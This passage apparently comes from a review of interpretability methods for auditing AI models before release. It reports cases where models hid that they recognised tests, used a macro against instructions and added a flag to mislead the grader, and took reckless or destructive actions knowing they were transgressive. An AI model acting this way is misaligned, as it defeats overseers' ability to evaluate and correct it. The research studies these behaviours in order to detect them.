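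Descriptions can also be wrong, and reconstruction error doesn't reveal this. The NLAs made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which didn't fall with training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they appeared on several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text, but not claims about the model's reasoning. A verbaliser may also add its own inferences, unlike an SAE, which computes each latent's strength with a simple formula. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the same objection and adds that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation.

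The verbaliser's origin may also affect whether auditors can trust it. Olah warned in 2023 that if people rely on AI to audit AI, the audit may fail in the same situations as other safety methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that because a verbaliser's training rewards complete descriptions, it might report honestly even if the original model wouldn't. This is plausible, but it hasn't been tested on a model that is trying to deceive its auditors.

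Activation oracles, a related method, are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether it represents the fact that the model is being tested. They are suited to looking for a specific property, but someone has to think to ask about it. In this study, rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by about 10%, and the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up answers based on cues in the question.

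The compute needed to describe a model's activity in words limits how much of it an audit can cover. At 500 tokens per activation, describing one layer's activations over a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens of text. A good chance of seeing the rare feature once requires covering 30 million tokens, which would take 15 billion tokens of text. SAEs need far less compute per token, and Anthropic was still developing new versions of them in June 2026.

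### Internal inspection before release

Anthropic already uses these methods when it assesses new models for release. An early success came in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting one direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team notes that the direction might also have carried concepts related to misalignment, but doubts that it did.

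In the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker early on. Researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. In another case, a tool returned a false result of 492, and the model reported its own correct answer of 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had computed beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

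Using NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They looked at 16 evaluations and counted a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned being tested. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met it, and both were about designing evaluations.

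The same method did worse than reading the model's output on a test designed to elicit blackmail. Only a small part of the model's long response expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and the randomly sampled tokens often missed that part. If 1% of the tokens carry a signal, 50 random tokens miss it 61% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare evaluations and don't treat it as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

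Researchers also used SAEs on Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, reports that they trained an SAE on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through a version of the model from late in training. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a* of the same summary reports that representations of rule violation and concealment were regularly active when the model did something it shouldn't, even if its written reasoning gave no sign of this. In one training transcript, the model used a macro against instructions and added a flag to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions described the flag as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

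Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. This is useful to know because more training on what the rules are would not fix a model that already knows it is breaking them.

All of these explain particular behaviours or are signs of a named property, and they remain informative even though the tools miss much of what the model represents. The assessment of Mythos Preview also concluded that there were no coherent misaligned goals, while acknowledging that the remaining risks were not negligible. An SAE on one layer can add only limited support to that negative conclusion, because finding nothing with an incomplete dictionary is weak evidence that nothing is there.

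Behaviour still strongly influences these judgments. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.
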